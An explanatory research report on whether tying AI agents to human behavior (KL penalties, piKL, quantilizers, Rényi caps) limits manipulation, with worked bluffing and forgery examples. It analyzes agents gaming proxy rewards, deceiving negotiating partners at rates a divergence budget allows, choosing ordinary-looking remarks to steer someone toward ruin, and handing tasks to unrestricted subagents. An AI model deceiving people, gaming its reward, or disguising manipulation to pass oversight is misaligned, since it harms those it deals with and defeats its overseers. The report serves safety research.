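# Does Anchoring an AI Agent to Human Behavior Limit Manipulation or Only Disguise It?

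## What it means to anchor an agent to human behavior

Anchoring an agent to human behavior means building it to pursue a goal while acting, statistically, much as people do in the same situations. Designers collect records of what people did, fit a model to those records, and let the agent seek a higher score as long as its behavior stays close to the model's. Researchers have built such agents for chess, Go, card games, driving and robotics, often because an agent that behaves like a person makes a better partner for people.

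The same restriction suggests a safety argument. If an agent may depart only slightly from what people do, perhaps it can do only slightly more damage than people do. Work on quantilizers, which are agents that pick at random among the better-scoring human-like actions, makes this argument precise. The argument would also apply to manipulation, such as lying to the people the agent deals with, playing on their fears, or steering them in ways they do not notice.

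### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A chess player who castles 60% of the time in a certain position, and pushes a pawn the other 40%, has a policy for that position. Nobody can write down the policy of people in general, so designers approximate it with an imitation model, a neural network trained to predict what a person would do. They then tie the agent to the model's policy, which is called the anchor policy.

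The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each action, divide the agent's probability by the anchor's and take the natural logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. With π for the agent's policy and τ for the anchor's:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

The unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero, and it is never negative.

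Suppose a negotiator can either state a true lowest price or bluff, and people in that role bluff 10% of the time. An agent that bluffs 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.04 nats from them. One that bluffs half the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that always bluffs has 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. An agent that never bluffs has a divergence of 0.11 nats, so it is further from people than the agent that bluffs twice as often as they do.

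The order of the two policies matters. The reverse quantity, D(τ‖π), averages over what people do instead of what the agent does. If an agent copies people nine times in ten and on the tenth does something no person ever does, its divergence is infinite in the first direction. In the reverse direction it is only 0.11 nats, because the average leaves out acts that people never perform. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used the first direction for one game and the reverse for two others. They remark that the exact form had not proved critical for their purposes, which were strong play and good prediction of human moves. The direction does matter to anyone who wants to know what an agent cannot do, because a finite limit on the first divergence rules out acts that people never perform, while a limit on the reverse does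 not.

### A price or a ceiling

A designer can use the divergence as a penalty or as a hard limit. With a penalty, the agent maximizes its score minus λ times the divergence, where λ (lambda) is the amount subtracted for each nat. With a hard limit, the agent maximizes its score while keeping the divergence at or below a set value.

The penalty and the hard budget give different results when the stakes change. If a bluff is worth one point more than the truth and λ is 1, the best policy under the penalty raises the bluffing rate from 10% to 23%, at a divergence of 0.07 nats. If the bluff is worth five points more, the agent at the same λ bluffs 94% of the time, at a divergence of nearly 2 nats. A hard budget of 0.07 nats would have held it at 23% however large the prize. For any one situation, some λ gives the same result as a given budget, but a λ chosen in advance does not fix how far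 the agent will go when the prize is larger.

In *DyDexHandover* (2025), on robot hands that throw and catch an object, the training objective includes a weighted KL divergence term that pulls the policy toward a human one, and a larger weight brings the throw closer to the human throw. The method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) instead limits the divergence from a human reference policy in every state. Some common training methods also limit KL divergence, but between successive versions of the same policy, to keep training stable, as the overview in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. This does not anchor the agent to human behavior, because many small steps can still take it far from how people act.

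### Why designers anchor agents

The main alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. This works without any human data in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it fails once the agent has to cooperate with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Partners can coordinate by any of a vast number of conventions, and people use only a few. Copies of an agent that train only with each other are unlikely to settle on those few, just as they would almost certainly not arrive at English if they invented a language together.

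The same problem occurs without language. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to win it. The "no-press" version forbids talk, so players can signal only through their moves. DORA, an earlier agent trained by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the full game poorly with anyone but itself. Driving has the same problem. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car trained only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

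Simply copying people produces weak agents. Maia is a chess engine that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Its strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, but Jacob and colleagues judge that it plays clearly below that level in all but the fastest games. Models that imitate master-level Go players have not got past the middle expert ranks. An imitation model learns people's mistakes along with their good moves, and it occasionally picks an unlikely action that is disastrous.

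### How piKL works

Jacob and colleagues' remedy was to search for good moves while charging the agent for its distance from an imitation model. Their algorithm for no-press Diplomacy is piKL, and each player in it maximizes

U(π) = expected score − λ · D(π‖τ)

On each turn the imitation model proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player. A second network, which also learned from human games, estimates how well each combination of actions would turn out. The algorithm then plays out the turn many times in simulation. After every round it works out how each action would have done against what the others chose, and it shifts probability toward the actions that did well, while the anchor pulls the other way. As the rounds go on, the policy approaches a simple form:

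π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

Here Q(a) is the average score of action a. The formula multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's score. When λ is large, the factor is close to one for every action, and the agent plays like the imitation model. When λ is small, slight differences in score produce enormous differences in the factor, and the agent takes whatever scores best. The negotiator whose bluff is worth one extra point bluffs 11% of the time when λ is 10, 23% when λ is 1, and more than 99.9% when λ is 0.1. An action with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero however well it scores, and the Diplomacy agent's shortlist of 30 also excludes actions that are only very unlikely.

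Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence of the resulting policy settles at or below the largest possible reward divided by λ. This bound is loose, because with scores between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.1 it is 10 nats, while the negotiator who always bluffs diverges by only 2.3. The evidence that piKL agents stay close to people therefore comes much more from measurement than from the theorem.

Bakhtin and colleagues later replaced the single λ with a value drawn at random from a range. Their agent also models the other players as staying close to the anchor, but uses a lower λ for its own play.

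### Stronger play, the same likeness

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the imitation model to guide a standard search through possible continuations. They measured how closely the agent resembled people by how often its most probable move was the one a person had made. For Maia1900, which imitates chess players rated in the 1900s, accuracy rose from 53.2% without search to 54.3% with it. In Go it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but surprising, since one would expect a stronger player to play less like the people it was trained to imitate. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the raw imitation model while still predicting human moves better than that model did. With the weakest pull toward the anchor, accuracy in chess fell to 52.4%, below its level without search.

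The trade-off appears over a wider range in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on one another's hints. A team can score up to 25 points. The figures are for teams in which both players run the same agent.

| Pull toward the anchor | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
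| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| λ = 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 20.2 |

At λ = 2, the agent's accuracy falls by about one point and its score more than doubles. At λ = 10, its accuracy does not fall, but its score still rises to 15.2.

In no-press Diplomacy, with λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ lowered to 0.001, it took 52.7% of the points against six copies of the imitation model, where an equally strong player would take 14.3%. The same search with no anchor took 46.5% and matched human moves less often.

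So an agent can become much stronger and still match people as well as it did before. This seems to be largely because some of the strength was easy to gain. In Hanabi, the anchored agent kept the human signaling conventions and cut out blunders, especially those that lose the whole game. But the test of likeness covers only the most probable move, so an agent could do something unusual once in a hundred turns and its accuracy would hardly change.

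### Anchored agents in 2025 and 2026

The method has spread, and recent results are good but not uniform. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a driving agent on 20 billion steps of simulated self-play, with a penalty for deviating from an anchor trained on just 30 minutes of human driving. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of test scenes, and the share of those collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The agent also kept larger gaps and yielded at intersections without a reward for either.

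A rival model that imitated 52 days of human driving scored higher than Cornelisse and colleagues' agent on a standard measure of realism (0.755 against 0.725) but caused more than twice as many collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues also used the reverse direction of KL, which penalizes acts people never perform only lightly. In their main test, the other cars replayed recorded human paths without reacting to the agent.

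Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used anchored self-play to build stand-ins for human Hanabi players from a collection of more than 100,000 games. Pure imitation scored zero in 71% of three-player games, and anchoring reduced that to 0.3%. But anchoring also lowered accuracy at predicting human moves by three to eight percentage points, so the 2021 finding that it could improve play without losing accuracy did not fully repeat. The method did badly with little data. An anchored agent given only 1,858 two-player human games averaged 12.8 points with the human stand-ins, while an agent trained without any human data averaged 21.0. Half an hour of data had been enough for driving, but Hanabi probably needs more because its players rely on elaborate conventions that a small sample does not reveal.

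For some tasks, anchoring is a well-established way to make agents that people can work alongside, although many of the tests use recordings or models of people instead of real people. None of these experiments measured manipulation, and in most of them the agent had hardly any means of manipulating anyone, since a chess engine or a simulated car cannot make promises. Cicero, a Diplomacy agent, can make promises because it negotiates in English.

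### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The second defines it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, a baseless suspicion or misplaced guilt. The third defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Some philosophers doubt that any single definition could cover all of these.

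*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers a narrower, influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion instead offers reasons the target can weigh, while coercion openly removes the target's other options. The paper treats deception as a kind of manipulation because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone without their noticing.

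In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation but described four dimensions: whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgment, but calls it only "often" covert. Three of the four dimensions are seriously disputed.

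Intent is the hardest criterion to apply to software. Susser and colleagues require it for manipulation, while the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how. Noggle's survey raises the case of an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps the ones that hold users longest. It may well settle on tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, though it intends nothing in the human sense. Carroll and colleagues propose attributing intent to a system when we can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed test for this. Dropping intent altogether is also a problem, because a system that stumbles once on a harmful trick while exploring would then count as a manipulator.

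People also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has simply been open to persuasion. But the target of a guilt trip or steady nagging usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues answer that these are mostly attempts at hidden influence that failed to stay hidden. That explains some guilt trips, but not a teenager who nags for a phone.

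Some manipulation appears to benefit its target, as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate to steer a patient toward an operation the patient needs. Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is a loss of autonomy. A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, counters that a person can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it by experiment. Measuring harm also requires judging how the person would have fared without the manipulation, and that judgment is contested for beliefs and preferences.

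In this report, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, whether or not anyone intended it and whether or not it did harm.

The KL divergence is calculated only from the agent's and the anchor's probabilities for each action. It doesn't measure what the agent was planning, what the other party noticed or how that person fared afterwards. If we replaced "bluff" with "offer a discount" in the negotiator example, every figure would stay the same. If anchoring limits manipulation, it must do so indirectly, through how often people manipulate in a given situation and how far the agent may exceed that rate. When manipulation would serve an agent's goal, does a fixed allowance for departing from human behavior keep the agent from manipulating people, or does it only ensure that the manipulation looks like something a person might have done?

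## The case that anchoring limits manipulation

People seldom do the worst things they could. Many negotiators bluff, but very few forge a document or ruin a client to close a deal. An agent anchored to human behavior keeps some of that restraint even as it outperforms people. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much restraint it keeps in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes.

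### How a quantilizer works

Taylor proposes an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they make up a fraction q of what people do. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to how often people take it. When q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

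Suppose the negotiator of the earlier example has four possible openings, listed here from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and q is 0.2.

| Opening | People | 0.2-quantilizer | Pure maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a rival offer | 0.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Bluff about the lowest price | 9.9% | 49.5% | 0% |
| State the true price and hold firm | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| State the true price and offer a discount | 50% | 0% | 0% |

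The top fifth of human behavior consists of all the forgeries, all the bluffs and a quarter of the firm offers. The quantilizer samples from this fifth, so it forges and bluffs five times as often as people do and makes firm offers the rest of the time. Forgery scores best, so a maximizer would forge every time. The quantilizer forges in only one negotiation in 200, because people hardly ever forge.

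The same limit holds for every action, with π and τ again standing for the agent's and the anchor's policies:

π(a) ≤ τ(a) / q

Now give each action a cost c(a), which can be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a) · c(a)

A q-quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much expected harm as the people it is anchored to. That limit is 10 times as much when q is 0.1 and 100 times as much when q is 0.01.

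Suppose people attempt a ruinous deception once in a million episodes, and the agent's conduct over a whole episode counts as a single action. A 0.01-quantilizer then attempts the deception at most once in ten thousand episodes. If each attempt costs the victim $10 million, the expected cost per episode is $10 with people and at most $1,000 with the agent. A maximizer that found the deception profitable would attempt it in every episode.

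### Nobody has to define manipulation

The bound in this derivation holds for any cost that is never negative. The cost could be 1 for every act that counts as manipulation under a definition that requires secrecy, and 0 for everything else. It could also follow a definition that includes open nagging, or weight each act by the harm it does. The guarantee therefore doesn't require anyone to settle philosophers' disagreements over intent and covertness before building the agent.

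Anchoring also doesn't require anyone to detect manipulation. A quantilizer may still manipulate, but it can use any tactic at most 1/q times as often as people do, even one that no designer has thought of. By contrast, if designers train a classifier to recognize manipulative messages and penalize the agent for them, an agent that seeks a high score has a reason to find whatever manipulation the classifier misses.

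In an example from MIRI, designers tell a system to reduce cancer rates. It might do so by spreading another fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. The goal as written permits this, but people almost never attempt it, so a quantilizer anchored to human behavior would be unlikely to attempt it either.

An agent might also get around its own restrictions by building another agent that has none. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) are less reassured in *Embedded Agency*, because a quantilizer that builds new agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers. Both points are right. The cap limits how often the agent hands a task to an unrestricted system, but not what that system does next. People also now commonly hand tasks to software agents, so the cap gives less protection here than it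 did in 2016.

### Why no other policy does better

Taylor also proved that a designer who wants this guarantee cannot get a higher score some other way. The proof has two steps.

If a policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times people's for every possible cost function, then the policy must take each action at most 1/q times as often as people do. Otherwise, we could choose a cost function that assigns a positive cost only to an action the policy takes more often than that, and the policy's expected cost would exceed the limit. A guarantee against every unknown cost is therefore equivalent to a cap on every probability ratio.

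The highest-scoring policy under the cap gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Moving any probability from a higher-scoring action to a lower-scoring one could only reduce the expected score. This policy uses exactly the top fraction q of the anchor's behavior, so it is a q-quantilizer.

The proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which acts are harmful. A designer who knows that forged documents are harmful can do better by banning them. But the proof shows that protecting against harms nobody has listed requires a cap on all actions, including harmless ones.

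### What the guarantee assumes

The cost bound is a theorem, but whether it makes an agent safe to use depends on the setting. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when it does. Carey divides the true value of an action into the proxy reward, which is the score given to the agent, and a hidden part that the score leaves out. For example, a lie that wins a sale has a high proxy reward and a hidden loss. Carey requires that the hidden part average no worse than −k across people's actions, for some small k. The idea is that people may leave a requirement out of the agent's instructions as long as they follow it themselves.

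If the hidden part is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. No other policy with the same cap has a better guarantee. The guarantee is useful only if hidden effects are always losses, people rarely cause them, and a modest improvement over human performance is enough.

**Hidden effects are losses only.** This assumption matters because hidden gains can mask hidden losses in the human average. Suppose financial advisers deceive a client in 1 meeting in 100, for a hidden loss of 100 points, and talk a client out of a disastrous purchase in another 1 in 100, for a hidden gain of 100 points. The hidden effects average zero, so k is zero and the advisers look like a safe base for a quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer ranked by sales could deceive clients in 10 meetings in 100 and never warn anyone, since warnings lose sales. The average hidden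 effect would fall from zero to −10 points per meeting, even though the quantilizer stayed within its cap of 10 times the human rate of deception, because it would no longer give the warnings that offset the losses.

Carey shows that the guarantee still holds when hidden gains are small, but it is weaker. If no action has a hidden gain above c, the worst-case loss rises from k/q to (k + (1 − q)c)/q. With k and q both at 0.01, the worst case is a loss of 1 point. Allowing hidden gains of up to 0.1 raises it to 10.9. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If gains are unlimited but losses are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimization, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer in between does worse.

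MIRI reports a related worry of Taylor's, that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose one unremarkable comment in 100 would lead a particular listener to make a ruinous decision, and another one in 100 would prevent it. People can't tell which comments these are, so they make both and the effects cancel. An agent that could tell, and whose score favored the ruinous decision, could make the harmful comment every time at q = 0.01. Anyone reading the transcript would find only things that people often say. This seems to me the most serious of the theoretical problems where manipulation is concerned, because much of a manipulator's skill lies in choosing which ordinary thing to say to whom.

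**People rarely cause the harm.** Demski and Garrabrant compare a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, but not if many of them are rotten. A ranking that favors rotten apples makes a bad pick more likely. The cap limits how often the agent does a particular act only if people do it less often than q. In the negotiation example, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the agent bluff 99% of the time and forge in the remaining 1%.

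**A modest improvement is enough.** If people's scores follow a bell curve, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.8 standard deviations above the typical person, a 0.01-quantilizer 2.7 and a 0.001-quantilizer 3.4. Each step allows ten times as much harm as the one before and adds less to the score. If a task calls for results that people achieve once in a million attempts, the designer would need a q of one in a million, and the agent could then deceive every time in a way that people do only once in a million attempts. Demski and Garrabrant describe q as a knob that keeps seeming to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

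Quantilizing also takes a lot of compute, because the simplest way to build a 0.01-quantilizer is to draw about 100 actions from an imitation model for each one the agent takes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that for models which generate text, this improves results too little to compete with training a bigger model for longer.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that differed from the real aim. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. For each game, Carey compared quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the human recordings and with a conventional agent that learned to maximize the proxy.

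| Game | Human recordings | Proxy reward | Real aim | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

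All three maximizers collected high proxy rewards but did badly at the real aim. The quantilizers beat them in every game but did not always beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 performed much better than the imitator, while those with larger values of q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

These results don't match the theory's predictions. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but the guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, the only environment where the hidden effects were never positive. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Carey's quantilizers learned by copying only the top-scoring fraction of the recordings, and the top 1% was 38 recordings in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball. Carey also notes that agents trained this way only approximate the quantilizer in the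 theorems.

The experiments are good evidence that a quantilizer exploits a faulty score less than a maximizer does, but weak evidence that it improves on copying people. They used only five training runs per setting, and the games included no one the agent could deceive.

### Is pure imitation safe?

A quantilizer has no safe starting point if exact imitation is itself dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept extinction, so an imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes the imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts such an outcome must explain carefully how the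 training fails.

Cohen and Hutter then rebut six attempts at such an account. In most of them, some part of the imitator acquires its own goals. According to one, an imitator may learn to achieve a goal optimally because that is a simpler rule than achieving it as a person would. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely distinguish human plans from optimal ones, and that its training data consist of human plans.

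A more worrying possibility is that a goal-seeking part of the network imitates people during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this part would only approve the output of another part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the goal-seeking part or repurpose it. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends on how engineers build the network.

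The argument applies only partly to manipulation. It works for extinction because no person has ever caused it, but people lie to each other every day, and a good imitator will too. The argument would apply to manipulation that no person has managed, such as deceiving millions of people at once with a lie tailored to each.

Matthew Barnett raised the best objection after Vasco Grilo (2024) posted the paper on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community. Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe but thinks the argument for it is weak. He says nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, and there is "zero data" on what people would do with that ability. Grilo replied that few people would want such power, since someone with $10 million has little reason to take great risks for $10 trillion. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would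 take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. He thinks imitators are safe because they will not be very powerful, which is no reason to trust their motives.

Barnett's objection seems right to me, and it matters at least as much for manipulation. A salesperson cannot hold ten thousand conversations at once or remember every customer's weak points. Large, individually tailored deceptions may be rare in the human record partly because people lack the skill and time. A low base rate that reflects inability is weak evidence of how an agent with the ability would behave. Geoffrey Miller added in the same discussion that the result depends on whom the system imitates, because some people do want mass death. Similarly, an agent anchored to the records of a fraudulent sales team would start from a high rate of fraud.

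The argument also assumes that the imitator stays accurate over long stretches, but a single early mistake can lead it into situations unlike any in the data. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed for this problem. It keeps several models of the person it copies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose. If the right model is among those it keeps, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person would.

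Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, its probability is bounded with the imitator in charge, and that the imitator's requests for help become rare. The event can be anything, including a ruinous deception, so this proof doesn't require a definition of manipulation either. In a toy simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped fitting their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client ever quit. But the proof requires the person's true policy to be on a list of candidates fixed in advance. The simulation had about half a million candidates, and a model of how someone talks to other people would need vastly more.

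Cohen and Hutter do not extend their assurance to agents that plan for reward over the long term, which they consider a real extinction risk. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and two colleagues (2025) later found that tying a reward-seeking agent to an imitator with a KL penalty does not reliably make it safe.

### A low base rate and a hard cap

For an agent that seeks reward, the case depends on a low base rate of serious manipulation and a hard cap on probability ratios. If people seriously manipulate someone in one conversation out of 100,000, and society can tolerate one in 1,000, the cap can be as high as 100. But if people do it in one conversation out of 50, no cap above 1 can guarantee a rate below 2%.

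Such caps are practical. An agent that draws N actions from the anchor and takes the highest-scoring one can never make an action more than N times as likely as it is under the anchor, because it can only choose an action that was drawn. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on this method for language models, also shows how to cap any target policy by cutting ratios above the limit down to it and spreading the leftover probability over responses that are still below it. Caps on separate messages multiply over a conversation, so the protection is strongest when one cap covers the whole exchange. Most anchored agents, including piKL, have no explicit cap. Their designers penalize or limit the average divergence, which is a weaker restriction.

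## The case that a small budget can buy a rare, decisive act

A limit on average divergence is weaker than a limit on maximum divergence because the average can stay low despite a rare extreme. An agent can act exactly like a person in most episodes and use its whole allowance on one kind of act in the rest. If that act is a well-timed lie that settles a negotiation, most of the agent's record will still look human.

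Suppose people carry out a ruinous deception in 1 episode out of 10,000, and the designers give the agent a divergence budget of 1 nat for a whole episode. The agent can then carry out the deception in about 15.5% of episodes, more than 1,500 times as often as people do.

### The price of a single act

Let p be the probability that a person carries out the deception in an episode, r the probability that the agent does, and B the budget. Sort all possible conduct into two groups, with and without the deception. Within each group, the average log-ratio can't be lower than the log-ratio of the group's total probabilities. This gives a limit on r:

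r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ B

With p at 1 in 10,000 and r at 15.5%, the first term is 0.155 × ln(1,550), or 1.14 nats. The second term is −0.14 nats, which is negative because the agent does everything else slightly less often than people do. The total is 1 nat. An agent can reach this limit exactly if it copies people in the other 84.5% of episodes and, when it deceives, chooses among deceptions in the same proportions as people do.

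The left side is zero when r equals p and rises steadily to ln(1/p) when r is 1, as *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes in a proof on another subject. Making the act certain therefore requires a budget of ln(1/p), which is 9.2 nats for the deception. The inequality also applies to rare good acts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to work out how far a language model must move from its starting point to solve problems it rarely solves.

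Rarity gives little protection because the budget needed for an act grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If people carried out the deception once in a million episodes instead of once in 10,000, the agent's limit would fall only from 15.5% to 9.5%. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a simpler bound, r · ln(r/p) − r ≤ B, where r is the agent's rate, p is the human rate and B is the budget. The agent's maximum rate is roughly B divided by ln(r/p), so it falls very slowly as p falls.

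A smaller budget does help. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, observe that an agent will seldom exploit a faulty score if the anchor seldom does and the divergence is small. But holding the deception to ten times the human rate would require a budget of only 0.0014 nats. The negotiator who bluffs 10% of the time could then bluff at most 11.6%, so this budget would also rule out nearly all useful improvement.

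Researchers have used much larger budgets. Cohen and colleagues gave language-model agents 10 or 20 nats per episode, and 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something the anchor does more than about once in 22,000 episodes. Their agents played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agents used most of the budget in the first few replies to switch to near-silence, and staying silent then used little more.

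### How large the prize must be

The event bound limits how often an agent can deceive, but an agent that seeks reward will reach that limit only if deception is the best use of its budget. Suppose people close a deal in 10% of episodes, and one deal in 1,000 involves the ruinous deception, so the human rate is again 1 in 10,000. If every deal is worth the same, the agent does best by closing more deals of both kinds. With a budget of 1 nat, it closes deals in 69% of episodes and deceives in 0.07%, about seven times the human rate.

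*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that when the reward is pass or fail, the best policy under a KL penalty has the same share of illegitimate successes among its successes as the anchor. This favors anchoring, but it holds only if a dishonest success scores no higher than an honest one. The table shows the highest-scoring policy within 1 nat of the anchor when deception scores higher.

| Value of the deception, in honest deals | Episodes with the deception | Episodes with an honest deal |
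|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 67% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 52% |
| 5 | 13% | 29% |
| 10 | 15% | 16% |

When a deception is worth as much as two honest deals, the agent already deceives more than 100 times as often as people do. When it is worth ten, the agent uses nearly its whole budget on deception and closes only slightly more honest deals than people do.

The divergence limit can't correct for this, because it contains no information about which successes are honest. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based only on the agent's record and an imperfect automatic checker can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking fewer right ones. They propose having someone audit a sample of the accepted answers.

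A designer might instead penalize the agent for the improbability of each act, subtracting λ · ln(1/τ(a)) from its score. This resembles a KL penalty but omits the part that favors spreading probability over many acts. Carey points out that such agents tend to settle on one fixed action, so their hidden losses have no limit. Suppose the most common human act accounts for half of what people do, and every act except the deception scores the same. Once the deception is worth 8.5λ more than the others, the agent chooses it in every episode. With the same advantage and the same λ, an agent under a KL penalty would choose it in about a third of episodes.

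### From the average to the cap

KL divergence and the ratio cap belong to one family of measures, the Rényi divergences. Each has an order, α:

D_α(π‖τ) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ π(a)^α · τ(a)^(1 − α)

At order 1, taken as a limit, this is the KL divergence, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012) explain in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (π(a) − τ(a))²/τ(a) over all actions. At infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so a limit on it is exactly the quantilizer's cap. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and the divergence never falls as the order rises. A budget of 1 nat therefore becomes stricter:

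| Limit of 1 nat on | Human rate 10% | Human rate 1 in 10,000 | Human rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | 69% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 49% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 31% | 0.062% | 0.00098% |
| Largest ratio (infinite order) | 27% | 0.027% | 0.00027% |

The stricter measures also restrict common acts, but much less than they restrict rare ones. Moving from KL to the cap lowers the agent's limit on a common act from 69% to 27%, but it lowers the limit on the deception more than 500-fold.

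*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016), which Taylor posted under the name jessicata, suggests using this family to blend imitation with optimization. A penalty of order 1 gives the exponential formula that piKL uses, and a penalty of infinite order gives a quantilizer. A commenter added that order 0 gives almost a pure maximizer, because the agent can avoid the penalty by giving a tiny probability to everything people do.

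Taylor warned that a penalty of finite order gives "not much of a guarantee" that the agent works as a person would. Her example is an AI system that can solve a Sudoku, but not by human methods. When it imitates a person, it usually fails to solve the puzzle. A quantilizer based on that imitation will usually fail too, unless the cap is very loose. An agent under a penalty of finite order, however, may raise the probability of a correct solution far above the imitation's.

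This warning is right for KL but too pessimistic for high orders. For any order above 1, the formula implies that r is at most (e^B · p) raised to the power (α − 1)/α. At order 2 this is a square root, so an act 100 times rarer among people becomes about ten times rarer in the agent. At order 10, the agent may carry out the deception about six times as often as people do, compared with 2.7 times under the cap. A moderate order can also protect the agent's overall performance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that chi-squared regularization can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

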